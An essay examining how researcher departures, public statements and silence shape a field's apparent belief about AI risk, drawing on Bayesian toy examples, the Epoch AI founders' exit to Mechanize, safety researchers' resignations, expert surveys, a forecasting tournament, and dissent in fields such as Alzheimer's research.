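Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can show how little colleagues learn from a silent departure. In an invented example, an organisation has 1,000 staff, 300 of whom think the usual risk estimate is too high. Over a year, 20% of these dissenters and 12% of the others leave. That is 60 dissenters and 84 others, so most of the people who leave are not dissenters, even though dissenters are much more likely to leave. A colleague who knows only that someone has left should raise the probability that the person was a dissenter from 30% to 60 in 144, or about 42%.

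How strongly a departure suggests dissent depends on how the two leaving rates compare. If well-paid jobs elsewhere raise the rates to 30% for dissenters and 25% for others, then 90 dissenters and 175 others leave, and only about 34% of those leaving are dissenters. Something similar may be happening at the big AI companies. Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026, according to data from the firm Zeki reported by Fortune (2026). Slower hiring could explain part of the change. If departures have also become more ordinary, each one is weaker evidence of what the person believed.

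A public explanation is far better evidence of dissent than a departure alone. Suppose 5% of the dissenters leave and announce that the risk is exaggerated, while only 0.2% of the others do, perhaps to please investors in a new company. The announcement is then 25 times as likely to come from a dissenter, and the chance that the person making it is a dissenter rises to about 91%. Public explanations also make a silent departure weaker evidence of dissent. Once the 15 outspoken dissenters are excluded, the chance that a silent leaver is a dissenter falls from 42% to about 35%, which is hardly more than for someone who stayed. Colleagues who want to know more would have to ask, for instance in an exit interview.

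### From the leaver's opinion to the risk itself

Even if his colleagues are certain that he disagreed, they may have learned nothing about AI from his departure. A colleague who already knew that 300 people disagreed has only learned that he was one of them. Unless she thinks he was better informed than the other 299, she should not change her own estimate.

If she didn't know how many people disagreed, she has learned a little. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a colleague like him would have a 31% chance of finding the usual estimate too high if no catastrophe is coming, and a 21% chance if one is. Learning for certain that he disagreed should lower her estimate to 7%. If she knows only that he left, and uses the first pair of leaving rates, it should fall to about 9.5%, a change small enough that she could reasonably ignore it.

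His reasons could move her estimate much further. If half of her 10% rests on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and he shows her an arithmetic mistake in the forecast, she might go down to 5%. She can check the arithmetic herself, whatever his motives for leaving.

### Three researchers leave Epoch AI

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced a company called Mechanize. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and forecasts its effects. Besiroglu had helped found Epoch in 2022, and it had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Fortune reported that Barnett had already left and that the other two planned to stay for about another month. Mechanize would build simulated workplaces where AI systems could practise whole jobs. Its aim was to automate the entire economy as soon as possible.

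People who had followed the three in public had little reason to be surprised. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum listened to three podcasts about Epoch in one week and summarised them. In the first, Besiroglu, Erdil and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, placed Epoch between academics, who had good models but did not take AI seriously, and the AI safety community, which they thought had the opposite problem. In the second, Barnett and Erdil debated each other, and the listener thought that by the last hour they were close to openly laughing at the traditional arguments for AI risk. The third was an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, who had invested in Mechanize. One of the founders had also said he expected human-level AI to take another 30 to 40 years.

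The departure therefore added little to what listeners already knew about the founders' beliefs, and nothing to the case for or against AI risk. It did raise the question of their sincerity, since they stood to make money. Another forum user set out three possibilities: they knew the company would do harm but wanted the money, they had talked themselves into thinking it harmless, or they honestly believed it would do good. The user had not followed the matter closely, but thought the founders' long record of scepticism was hard to reconcile with the first two. That seems right, because people are easier to believe when they voiced an opinion before they could profit from it.

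Sevilla stayed at Epoch, but he told the forum that his views had changed too. He had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and as he learned more, he wrote, "I have become more skeptical of AI Risk". On balance he supported faster development. He was not very worried about a violent takeover, but he was concerned that AI would concentrate power and that people would gradually lose influence. He said that his staff held a variety of views and that people who disagreed with him relied on Epoch's research. He also said he had changed his mind often and explaining every change took a lot of time. His readers learned that a well-informed person had become less worried, but not which evidence had persuaded him.

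Some of the anger concerned his motives. Sevilla had written that he selfishly wanted his friends and family to benefit from AI, and that whether rapid growth came in 10 years or 20 might matter a great deal to his older relatives. He would refuse a 100-year delay even if convinced that it would cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. Critics found this too partial for someone in his position. His defenders replied that nobody would have complained about him loving his family if he had wanted AI to slow down. They had a point, since plenty of people campaign against AI for their children's sake.

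Holly Elmore, head of the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor". Others asked more politely whether Epoch owed its donors a refund. In early 2023 it had raised money to last until September 2025, and a donor who wanted to reduce AI risk might not have funded it for that long if he had known how its leaders' views would develop. Several people answered that Epoch had never promised to be a safety organisation and that its donors had received the forecasts they paid for.

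### Hiring for shared values

One forum user wrote that groups forecasting or testing AI needed to be more careful about whom they hired, because three departures from one organisation were unlikely to be a coincidence. The user called the launch "a massive burning of the commons". Forecasting groups benefit from staff who disagree with one another and from outsiders who share information freely, but both depend on trusting the staff not to use what they learn to speed AI up. Funders would now also have more reason to hesitate before paying for Epoch's work.

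A critic replied that if an organisation hires only people who expect powerful AI soon and fear it, its forecasts will repeat its hiring criteria. The first user had not meant that, and posted and endorsed a compromise written by ChatGPT. Under it, staff could hold any view of the risk if they accepted a norm, or possibly a contract, against leaving to found companies that accelerate AI. The critic thought a weak norm would stop nobody and a strong one would deter the independent-minded people a forecasting group needs. Much of this objection was already in ChatGPT's text, which included a warning that the group might lose its variety of opinion anyway if only the most worried applicants accepted the terms.

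The compromise is fair in principle, because it restricts what people do and leaves them free to think the risk is small, but it would be hard to apply. An employer can't know at an interview what an applicant will do in three years, but can easily find out what she has said on a podcast. The founders of Mechanize had been open about their doubts, so an employer trying to avoid a repeat would watch for applicants who sound like them. If, say, 5 in 100 openly sceptical applicants would go on to found such a company, an employer who rejected all 100 would turn away 95 who would not, while sceptics who kept quiet would still get through.

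Junior researchers would notice, and voice would become riskier for anyone with a low risk estimate who hoped to be hired or promoted. More of them would keep their doubts to themselves until they resigned, and their employers would have less warning of another departure like the one that led to Mechanize.

Supporters of stricter hiring still have a reasonable case, even if they aren't certain of doom. One participant put the risk of extinction at perhaps 1 in 1,000 and still thought that speeding up AI was bad. That risk amounts to about eight million expected deaths. The same participant pointed out that projects meant to reduce the danger had often ended up advancing the technology, so funders could fairly weigh that possibility against the risk of an echo chamber. Someone else worried that if optimists can easily find profitable work that depends on their staying optimistic, even honest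 ones will find it harder to change their minds later.

Mechanize soon narrowed its first target to software engineering, according to an update in the same discussion. An effective altruist who had invested in the company later reported that it had no trouble raising money and that his stake had done well. He had given about $450,000 to animal welfare in five months and would have given less without that investment. On LessWrong, one user complained that the founders had basically used Open Philanthropy's money to develop a start-up idea. When challenged, the user could cite only the funder's grants to Epoch and a half-remembered tweet. Nobody seems to have studied whether forecasting groups have hired fewer sceptics since 2025.

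### Leaving because the danger seems greater

People who leave in alarm are more likely to say so, but their statements vary a lot in how much they reveal. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike both resigned in May 2024. They had jointly led the company's work on controlling very advanced AI. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He also said that his team had struggled to get computing power, a claim his colleagues could check. Sutskever's farewell post said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". From these statements alone, readers would have thought that Leike was alarmed and Sutskever content, but press reports linked both departures to disputes over safety.

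Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left the company on 9 February 2026. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) printed his letter to colleagues in full. "The world is in peril," he wrote, from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He said that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but gave no example. He praised his colleagues warmly and said he hoped to study poetry. The letter contains no risk estimate, so readers cannot tell from it whether Sharma's own estimate was higher than his colleagues' or the same.

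On the same day, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there helping to shape safety policies and how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In an essay for the *New York Times*, she accepted that advertising was not wrong in itself. She objected that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that a company could use this to manipulate them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reported that she did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises about this. Her reasons are much clearer than Sharma's, and readers can judge them without knowing her. But they are about privacy and manipulation, so it would be a guess to count her among the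 people leaving because they expect a catastrophe.

Other exits from Anthropic that winter show the risk of guessing why someone left. Two researchers left to "start something new". Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety there, went to OpenAI to run its preparedness work. He wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time. If he had left without saying so, former colleagues might have concluded that he had stopped worrying.

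### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 reached more people than any other departure. Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in seven posts. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within five days the first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg points out that the size of the audience does not make the warning more credible. People were already angry about data centres, and a claim can spread through repetition, whether or not it is true.

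Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He gave up money to express his opinion, though he kept his shares in OpenAI, whereas the founders of Mechanize stood to gain from theirs. His sacrifice makes it easier to believe that he was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

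Coxon also wrote that senior people in the industry softened their language for the press but "express fear privately", a claim his colleagues were able to confirm. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A few days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo argues in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that these replies mattered more than the resignation. They probably did matter more as evidence of what people inside the company believe, because a current employee has little to gain by confirming an embarrassing claim.

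The replies also suggest that Coxon and the people he left behind held broadly similar views of the danger but disagreed about what to do. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei proposed to control the pace without halting training. An outsider would have had no evidence for assuming that Coxon's risk estimate was higher than those of the people who stayed.

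Coxon's posts offered little that others could examine on whether AI really is that dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had produced no emails or specific incidents of negligence. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to eventually make it cut corners. Forlini did see an advantage in Coxon's vagueness, because other researchers may find it easier to speak up if nobody expects them to prove their case first.

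Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies shared his views, but he gave their agreement less weight than Axios did. In his experience, people at these companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. These are impressions from his own and his friends' conversations. If he is right, though, the agreement may partly be an information cascade, in which employees adopt views because their colleagues hold them, and it would then be better evidence about the mood at these companies than about AI.

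### What leavers may say

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. Others have found that leaving brought new restrictions. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

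A non-disparagement agreement of this kind makes departures harder to interpret. If everyone in the invented organisation had signed one that covered the subject, the 15 informative announcements would disappear. Colleagues would see 144 people leave without comment and know only that about 42% of them had disagreed.

Such terms affect the two kinds of dissenter unequally. A former employee who says that an AI company may kill everyone is plainly criticising it, but one who says that the danger is tiny criticises the company only if he adds that it exaggerates the danger for publicity. At a non-profit that raises money by warning about AI, the person with the low estimate would instead be the one at risk of breaking the agreement.

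Whistleblower laws protect a narrower kind of speech. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing or gagging certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and protects them only if they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Coxon worked on pretraining and posted on social media, so the law would probably not have protected him. One journalist quoted by Forlini said that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he revealed no private information about either company.

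Most disagreement over risk estimates falls outside these rules. A researcher who thinks the risk is 30% when her managers say 10% can't point to an offence, and one who thinks it is 1% has no danger to report. Confidentiality agreements also restrict both, because the evidence most likely to persuade other people, such as tests of an unreleased model, is often what a company is entitled to keep secret. Someone who leaves may therefore be free to state her estimate but not to explain how she reached it.

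## How exit and silence change the field's apparent belief

Colleagues learn little about AI from one resignation, but several resignations can change a field's average risk estimate. Silence among the people who stay can also change it, and the effects may be large even if nobody learns anything new about the danger.

### A field of 100 researchers

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 20 privately put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, 30 put it at 10%, 30 at 30% and 20 at 70%. Their mean estimate is 26.4%. Ten of the people at 2% then leave for other work. The mean among the remaining 90 rises to 29.1%, though nobody has changed their mind.

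Now suppose that people with higher estimates are more willing to state them publicly. Of those still in the field, 20% of the people whose estimate is 2% state it publicly, as do 40% of those at 10%, 60% of those at 30% and 80% of those at 70%. A journalist who wrote down every public estimate would hear from 48 people, and only two of them would say 2%. The mean of the public estimates would be 37.2%.

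The 42 silent researchers hear the same thing, and each moves their estimate 30% of the way towards 37.2%. Someone at 2% goes up to about 12.6%, and someone at 70% comes down to about 60%. The mean private estimate in the field is now about 31.5%.

Silence raised the mean estimate by about 8 points, while exit raised it by less than 3. Silence removed 42 people from the average and exit removed ten. The order of events doesn't explain the difference, since the same pattern of silence would have raised the mean from 26.4% to 35.8% if nobody had left. Even if all 20 people who estimated 2% had left, the mean would have reached only 32.5%.

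This comparison depends on using the mean. The median, the middle estimate when all are ranked from lowest to highest, starts at 20%, halfway between 10% and 30%. It rises to 30% when the ten people leave and is still 30% among those who speak. Someone looking only at medians would therefore attribute the whole shift to exit.

The opposite pattern is also possible. In the right-hand column below, ten of the people at 70% leave, and the least alarmed are the most willing to speak.

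| | Low estimates leave or go quiet | High estimates leave or go quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Private mean at the start | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Private mean after ten leave | 29.1% | 21.6% |
| Mean of public estimates | 37.2% | 14.8% |
| Private mean after the silent adjust | 31.5% | 19.5% |

An outsider could therefore hear an estimate of 37% or 15% from fields whose members began with identical opinions. Exit shifts the apparent belief more in the reversed case, because 70% is much further from the original mean than 2% is.

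AI companies may have been closer to the reversed case until September 2026. That month, Jacob Coxon's posts prompted other people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak up, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Paul Christiano warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

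### Hiding an opinion

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for what people do when they misrepresent what they want or think because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who had secretly hoped for them.

One effective altruist described a mild version of this. They noticed that they gave lower forecasts for advanced AI than they held when talking to people who might be put off by high probabilities. They also answered 65% in a survey of researchers but felt uneasy doing so, even though they believed the survey was anonymous, because they expected reputable colleagues to answer 10%. Someone with a low estimate could feel the same pressure in a group where the usual answer is 50%.

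Preference falsification involves saying something false, whereas the researchers in the example only kept quiet. Falsification can distort the average less than silence does. If the eight silent people at 2% had spoken up and claimed 10%, the mean of the public estimates would have been 33.3%, which is closer to the true mean than the 37.2% that resulted from their silence. They would have misled people about their own estimates, but listeners would have known that many researchers were fairly calm.

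The warnings that followed Coxon's resignation may have come from people who had hidden their worries until others spoke up, but some of them had said similar things in public before, and AI had also improved. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that by November more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These researchers might have been admitting to old worries or reacting to recent progress, and one survey can't separate the two.

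### Borrowing an opinion

Unlike preference falsification, an information cascade changes people's private opinions, and it can do so even when everyone is honest and reasonable.

Suppose several researchers each find one private clue about whether AI is dangerous, and each clue is right two times in three. They announce "dangerous" or "safe" in turn, hearing the earlier announcements but not the clues behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own clue. If the first two say "dangerous", a third researcher whose clue points to "safe" should still say "dangerous", because two clues outweigh one. She would say "dangerous" whatever her clue was, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her announcement and is in the same position, as is everyone after him. The first two clues will both be wrong one time in nine, and a thousand people could then agree on the wrong answer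 based on only those two clues.

Stating percentages should make this less likely. If the third researcher says "67%" but would have said "89%" with a different clue, listeners can work out what she found, but only if she also says whom she listened to.

The silent researchers in the field of 100 make the simpler mistake of assuming that the average public estimate is the average of everyone's estimates. If they knew how willing each group was to talk, they could correct for this by counting each public estimate of 2% five times, each estimate of 10% two and a half times, and so on, which would bring the mean back to 29.1%. But they don't know how willing each group is, and no weighting of public estimates would show that ten people had left.

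If they kept adjusting each year, their private estimates would all approach 37.2%. An anonymous survey would then appear to confirm the public figure, even though that figure began as a mistake about who was talking.

### Never forming an opinion

*Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) models an earlier step, in which people decide whether to keep thinking for themselves. Thinking independently takes effort and is visible to others. For example, an investment committee member who wants to be able to spot a bad proposal has to question the reasoning behind ordinary ones too. Her colleagues can't tell whether she is being careful or hostile, and they stop cooperating with people they suspect of hostility.

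A member who asks such a question attracts more suspicion when few others do. In an invented example, members ask 45 sincere questions a month and troublemakers ask five, so a question has a 90% chance of being sincere. If members ask only five and troublemakers still ask five, the chance falls to 50%. Members then have more reason to stop asking, and eventually to stop forming the judgments that would lead them to ask. The same wish for approval can therefore sustain a group where everyone asks questions or one where almost nobody does.

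Galindo-Silva's main addition is an account of how a group recovers independent judgment. Protecting dissenters brings out whatever judgment people already have, but rebuilding what was lost takes longer because members change their habits only occasionally. A group with too little judgment left cannot recover on its own, while one with somewhat more may recover if its members expect it to. Protection can do harm at first if the opinions it brings out aren't good enough to act on.

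In AI safety, a funder who sincerely promised never to punish sceptics might hear very little and conclude that everyone agreed, even though some of the quiet researchers had no estimate of their own to reveal. The Finnish data scientist, for example, spent years failing to form an opinion, although nobody had punished her.

Galindo-Silva's model is theoretical, and its results are partly reassuring. In the model, questioning becomes safer as it becomes more common, and people on LessWrong question one another constantly. Any trap would probably be more local, for example in an office where people argue every day about when powerful AI will arrive but regard the danger itself as settled.

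### Objections that nobody stays to develop

The invented field also lost the arguments that the ten researchers who left would have developed. Nuño Sempere thinks this kind of selection has a strong effect. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he writes that a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into looking for counterarguments.

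Sempere quotes a colleague from Samotsvety, his forecasting group, on people who "bounce off" the subject. Someone whose first reaction is that the risk can't be more than one in a million probably won't spend years as a dissident in the field when she could do something else. The colleague's examples were neuroscientists who doubted that larger networks would be enough, engineers who found progress slow, and policy specialists who expected AI to be safe by default. The AI safety community would probably have good answers to the reasons these people gave when asked, but their objections might be much stronger if they had worked on them for years.

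Suppose a hundred people find the case for AI risk convincing and spend 1,000 hours each developing it, while a hundred others find it unconvincing and spend five hours each saying why. The first group puts in 100,000 hours and the second puts in 500. A newcomer who read the best essays from both sides would find the case for risk far more polished, whichever side was right.

The colleague compared this to religious argument. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so even a fair-minded reader may conclude that the defenders have the better arguments. Sempere recalled taking a while to understand Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence and then to see why they fail.

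He was also uneasy about how people change their minds. He had heard enthusiasts say that each newcomer rejects their account of doom for a different reason, so they can persuade each person by answering one objection. Nobody then has to consider all the objections together. If ten independent objections each had a 10% chance of being right, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was, though one good objection might lower the risk only a little.

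This argument weakens the claim that sceptics must be wrong because their published objections are poor, but it does not show that the case for AI risk is wrong. As the Samotsvety colleague acknowledged, supporters of evolution also had a large stock of answers to creationists, and they were right. The early supporters of a correct but unpopular theory would also look much like the AI safety community.

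Sempere put the chance of doom at around 10%, so he hadn't dismissed the risk. He was objecting to estimates such as 80% by 2070. He warned that he was largely reacting to views he had come across between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. He had also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more worried about AI, and he suspected social pressure. But they would also have met people who knew more about AI than their old friends did, which could be a good reason for their estimates to rise.

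### Sceptics are selected too

Comparing AI safety researchers with people outside the field is an imperfect way to measure the bias, because people outside the field have also chosen their work. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a forum discussion about low estimates from general forecasters, one participant accepted that perhaps only people who put the risk above 1% become AI safety researchers, but added that this "cuts both ways", because forecasters who put it above 1% might already have left forecasting to work on AI safety.

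Suppose 100 forecasters have exactly the same spread of opinions as the field of 100 researchers. If ten forecasters at 70% move to AI safety, the forecasters' mean falls to 21.6% and the researchers' mean rises to 30.4%. The means now differ by almost nine points, though they began equal and nobody changed their mind.

Nobody knows how many forecasters have made this move, so we can't tell whether the two biases cancel out. The reply also doesn't supply the missing objections, since a general forecaster who stays in forecasting won't spend years on AI either. But Sempere's complaint is less true than when he made it, because Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor now have a non-profit that develops a rival account of AI's future.

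Others in the same discussion suspected AI safety workers of exaggerating the danger because their jobs and status depend on it. One participant replied that AI developers could just as easily be accused of playing it down for profit. Both motives may be real, but we can't tell from them whose estimate is closer to the truth.

### Different samples, different estimates

Survey estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who responds. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was about 50%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, but the wording also differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years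 between the surveys.

Estimates differ widely even among AI safety researchers. In two surveys from around 2021, one found a median estimate of 30% for catastrophe from AI systems that don't do what people intended. The other found 10%, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the estimate. Yudkowsky's research institute supplied five of the 27 people who named an employer in the first survey, and one of 43 in the second. Its staff had a median of 70%. Without them and the people who named no employer, the first survey's median was still 26%, so they don't explain the whole gap. The second survey also offered 14 possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

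### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) investigated the reasons for such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded (about 10%). Only about ten respondents were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship where Field ran the survey.

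Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The groups were closer on whether technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, and 77% of all respondents agreed that they should. Many respondents evidently think the risks are overstated but still warrant concern.

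Field also found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Sempere's argument predicts the same correlation between scepticism and unfamiliarity, but with the causation reversed. People who found the idea of AI catastrophe silly would have had little reason to learn what instrumental convergence was.

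An experiment within the survey could have helped decide between these explanations. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short readings. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that the readings made a difference. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. However, the readings took under five minutes, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

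### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 169 participants to predict threats to humanity and try to persuade one another, and offered money for good arguments and forecasts. The participants included experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, as well as superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events up to about two years ahead.

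The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that most of the roughly 20-point gap between sceptics and worried forecasters remained after a later, more structured debate.

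These results suggest that the final step in the field of 100, in which silent members moved 30% of the way towards their colleagues without hearing any arguments, is too strong. But one tournament participant described teammates as mostly anonymous usernames, and people may adjust more towards colleagues they know and admire than towards strangers paid to persuade them.

Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk thought other participants' long-range estimates were higher than they were. People who mostly hear from alarmed colleagues would make this mistake, but so would people who assume that others think as they do. The finding therefore doesn't show that silence misled these participants.

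The two groups also differed in ways that had little to do with expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Because more than half the experts dropped out, the median estimate of everyone who started could have been almost anything.

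### Scoring the forecasts

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers could score 38 short-range questions out of the tournament's 172. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6% among experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

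These results count against dismissing AI risk because progress looked slow, as some of the people who bounced off had done. They are less useful for judging the risk estimates, since someone can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether it will kill people. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. The more accurate participants did not have consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

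The scores suggest why losing one end of a field's opinions matters. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a large improvement. Combining forecasts helps because people's mistakes differ and partly cancel out. It helps less if people who make one kind of mistake leave or keep quiet, or if everyone has copied the same person.

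Neither Field's survey nor the tournament can show why specialists and outsiders disagree. Specialists might worry more because they know more, or because people who worry more become specialists. Less worried specialists might also have quit, and neither project was designed to question people who had left the field. Neither project compared what the same people said in public and in private.

Repeating the surveys anonymously would reveal some hidden estimates, but not those of people who had already adopted their colleagues' views. Galindo-Silva reaches a similar conclusion about behaviour. Observers can't tell whether a group's quiet members are hiding an opinion or never formed one if they see the group under only one set of social pressures and don't know how many questions go unnoticed or come from troublemakers.

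## Dissenters in other scientific fields

Nobody knows how many people with doubts about AI risk estimates have left the field or never joined it. Economists have measured something similar in biomedical research by counting the people who began publishing on a subject after its leading scientist died.

### After a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, started with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, of whom 452 had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. They used keywords, titles and abstracts to find papers on the same narrow topics as those each scientist's laboratory had published in the five years before the death. This gave them 3,076 small subfields that had lost an elite scientist. They compared these with 31,142 subfields whose elite scientists were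 still alive, matching them on the scientist's age and the original paper's journal, year and number of citations.

After a star died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had offset the whole decline. Most of it came from scientists who had done little or no work on the subject before, and hardly any from the star's established rivals. These outsiders asked the subfield's usual questions but brought newer ideas from elsewhere. The number of their papers among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%.

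A star's fame mattered more than any direct power to block outsiders' grants and papers. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a highly cited star and by about 4% after the death of a less cited one. In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that assess grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the mere prospect of challenging someone so eminent had kept outsiders away.

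These barriers could outlast the star scientist. Fewer outsiders seemed to enter fields where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, or where researchers mostly wrote papers with one another, though some of these differences may be due to chance. AI safety is at least as close-knit, so a famous researcher could discourage outsiders there too, without wanting to or knowing it.

The study shows that outsiders stayed away, but not that they disagreed with anyone. Their papers seldom overturned earlier work. The biggest increases came in subfields that had already been losing momentum, so some outsiders may have stayed out earlier because the star was doing the work well. They also published no more in total than before, so other subjects lost what these subfields gained. Azoulay and colleagues therefore don't claim that science as a whole benefited, and they warn against assuming that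 other fields work the same way.

### Four disputes

The study also can't show what happens to people who do disagree openly. Four well-known disputes give some idea.

| Field | Who paid | What dissenters did | Was the consensus right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Government, drug companies, charities | Changed subject, founded companies, or stayed and lost grants | Partly, at best |
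| String theory | Governments and universities | Wrote popular books from secure jobs | Nobody knows |
| Climate science | Mostly governments | Blogged, testified and, in one case, resigned | Yes, on the main points |
| Ape language | Research grants, later private donors | Published negative results | No |

### Alzheimer's researchers who doubted amyloid

For more than 30 years, most Alzheimer's researchers have blamed a protein fragment called beta-amyloid, which forms clumps in patients' brains. They had good reason to, because rare mutations that raise amyloid levels cause the disease in middle age, and mice bred to produce human amyloid recovered some of their memory when researchers removed the amyloid.

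In 2019 the science writer Sharon Begley interviewed, for the health publication STAT, more than two dozen scientists with other ideas about Alzheimer's. In a passage quoted by The Free Press, she wrote that the most influential researchers had "systematically thwarted alternative approaches", and that several scientists had called them "a cabal". Rachael Neve, who had helped to discover one of the mutations, told Begley that an official at one of the NIH's institutes had warned her to collaborate with amyloid researchers or get no more of its grants. She moved to gene editing. Malú Tansey, who suspected inflammation, now works mainly on Parkinson's disease. Both had skills in demand in neighbouring fields, like an engineer who can leave an AI safety non-profit for an AI company. A count of papers on Alzheimer's would have shown fewer doubters without showing why they had left.

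The way funders combined reviewers' scores made it even harder for dissenters to get grants. A former reviewer for the Alzheimer's Association, a US charity, wrote on the Good Science Project's website that he or she might give a proposal unrelated to amyloid a 9, while an amyloid supporter gave it a 1. The charity then told them to agree on a score. Ruth Itzhaki, who thought a herpes virus might cause the disease, applied to the same charity in 2004. One of her four reviewers gave her application top marks, but two were dismissive and she got no funding.

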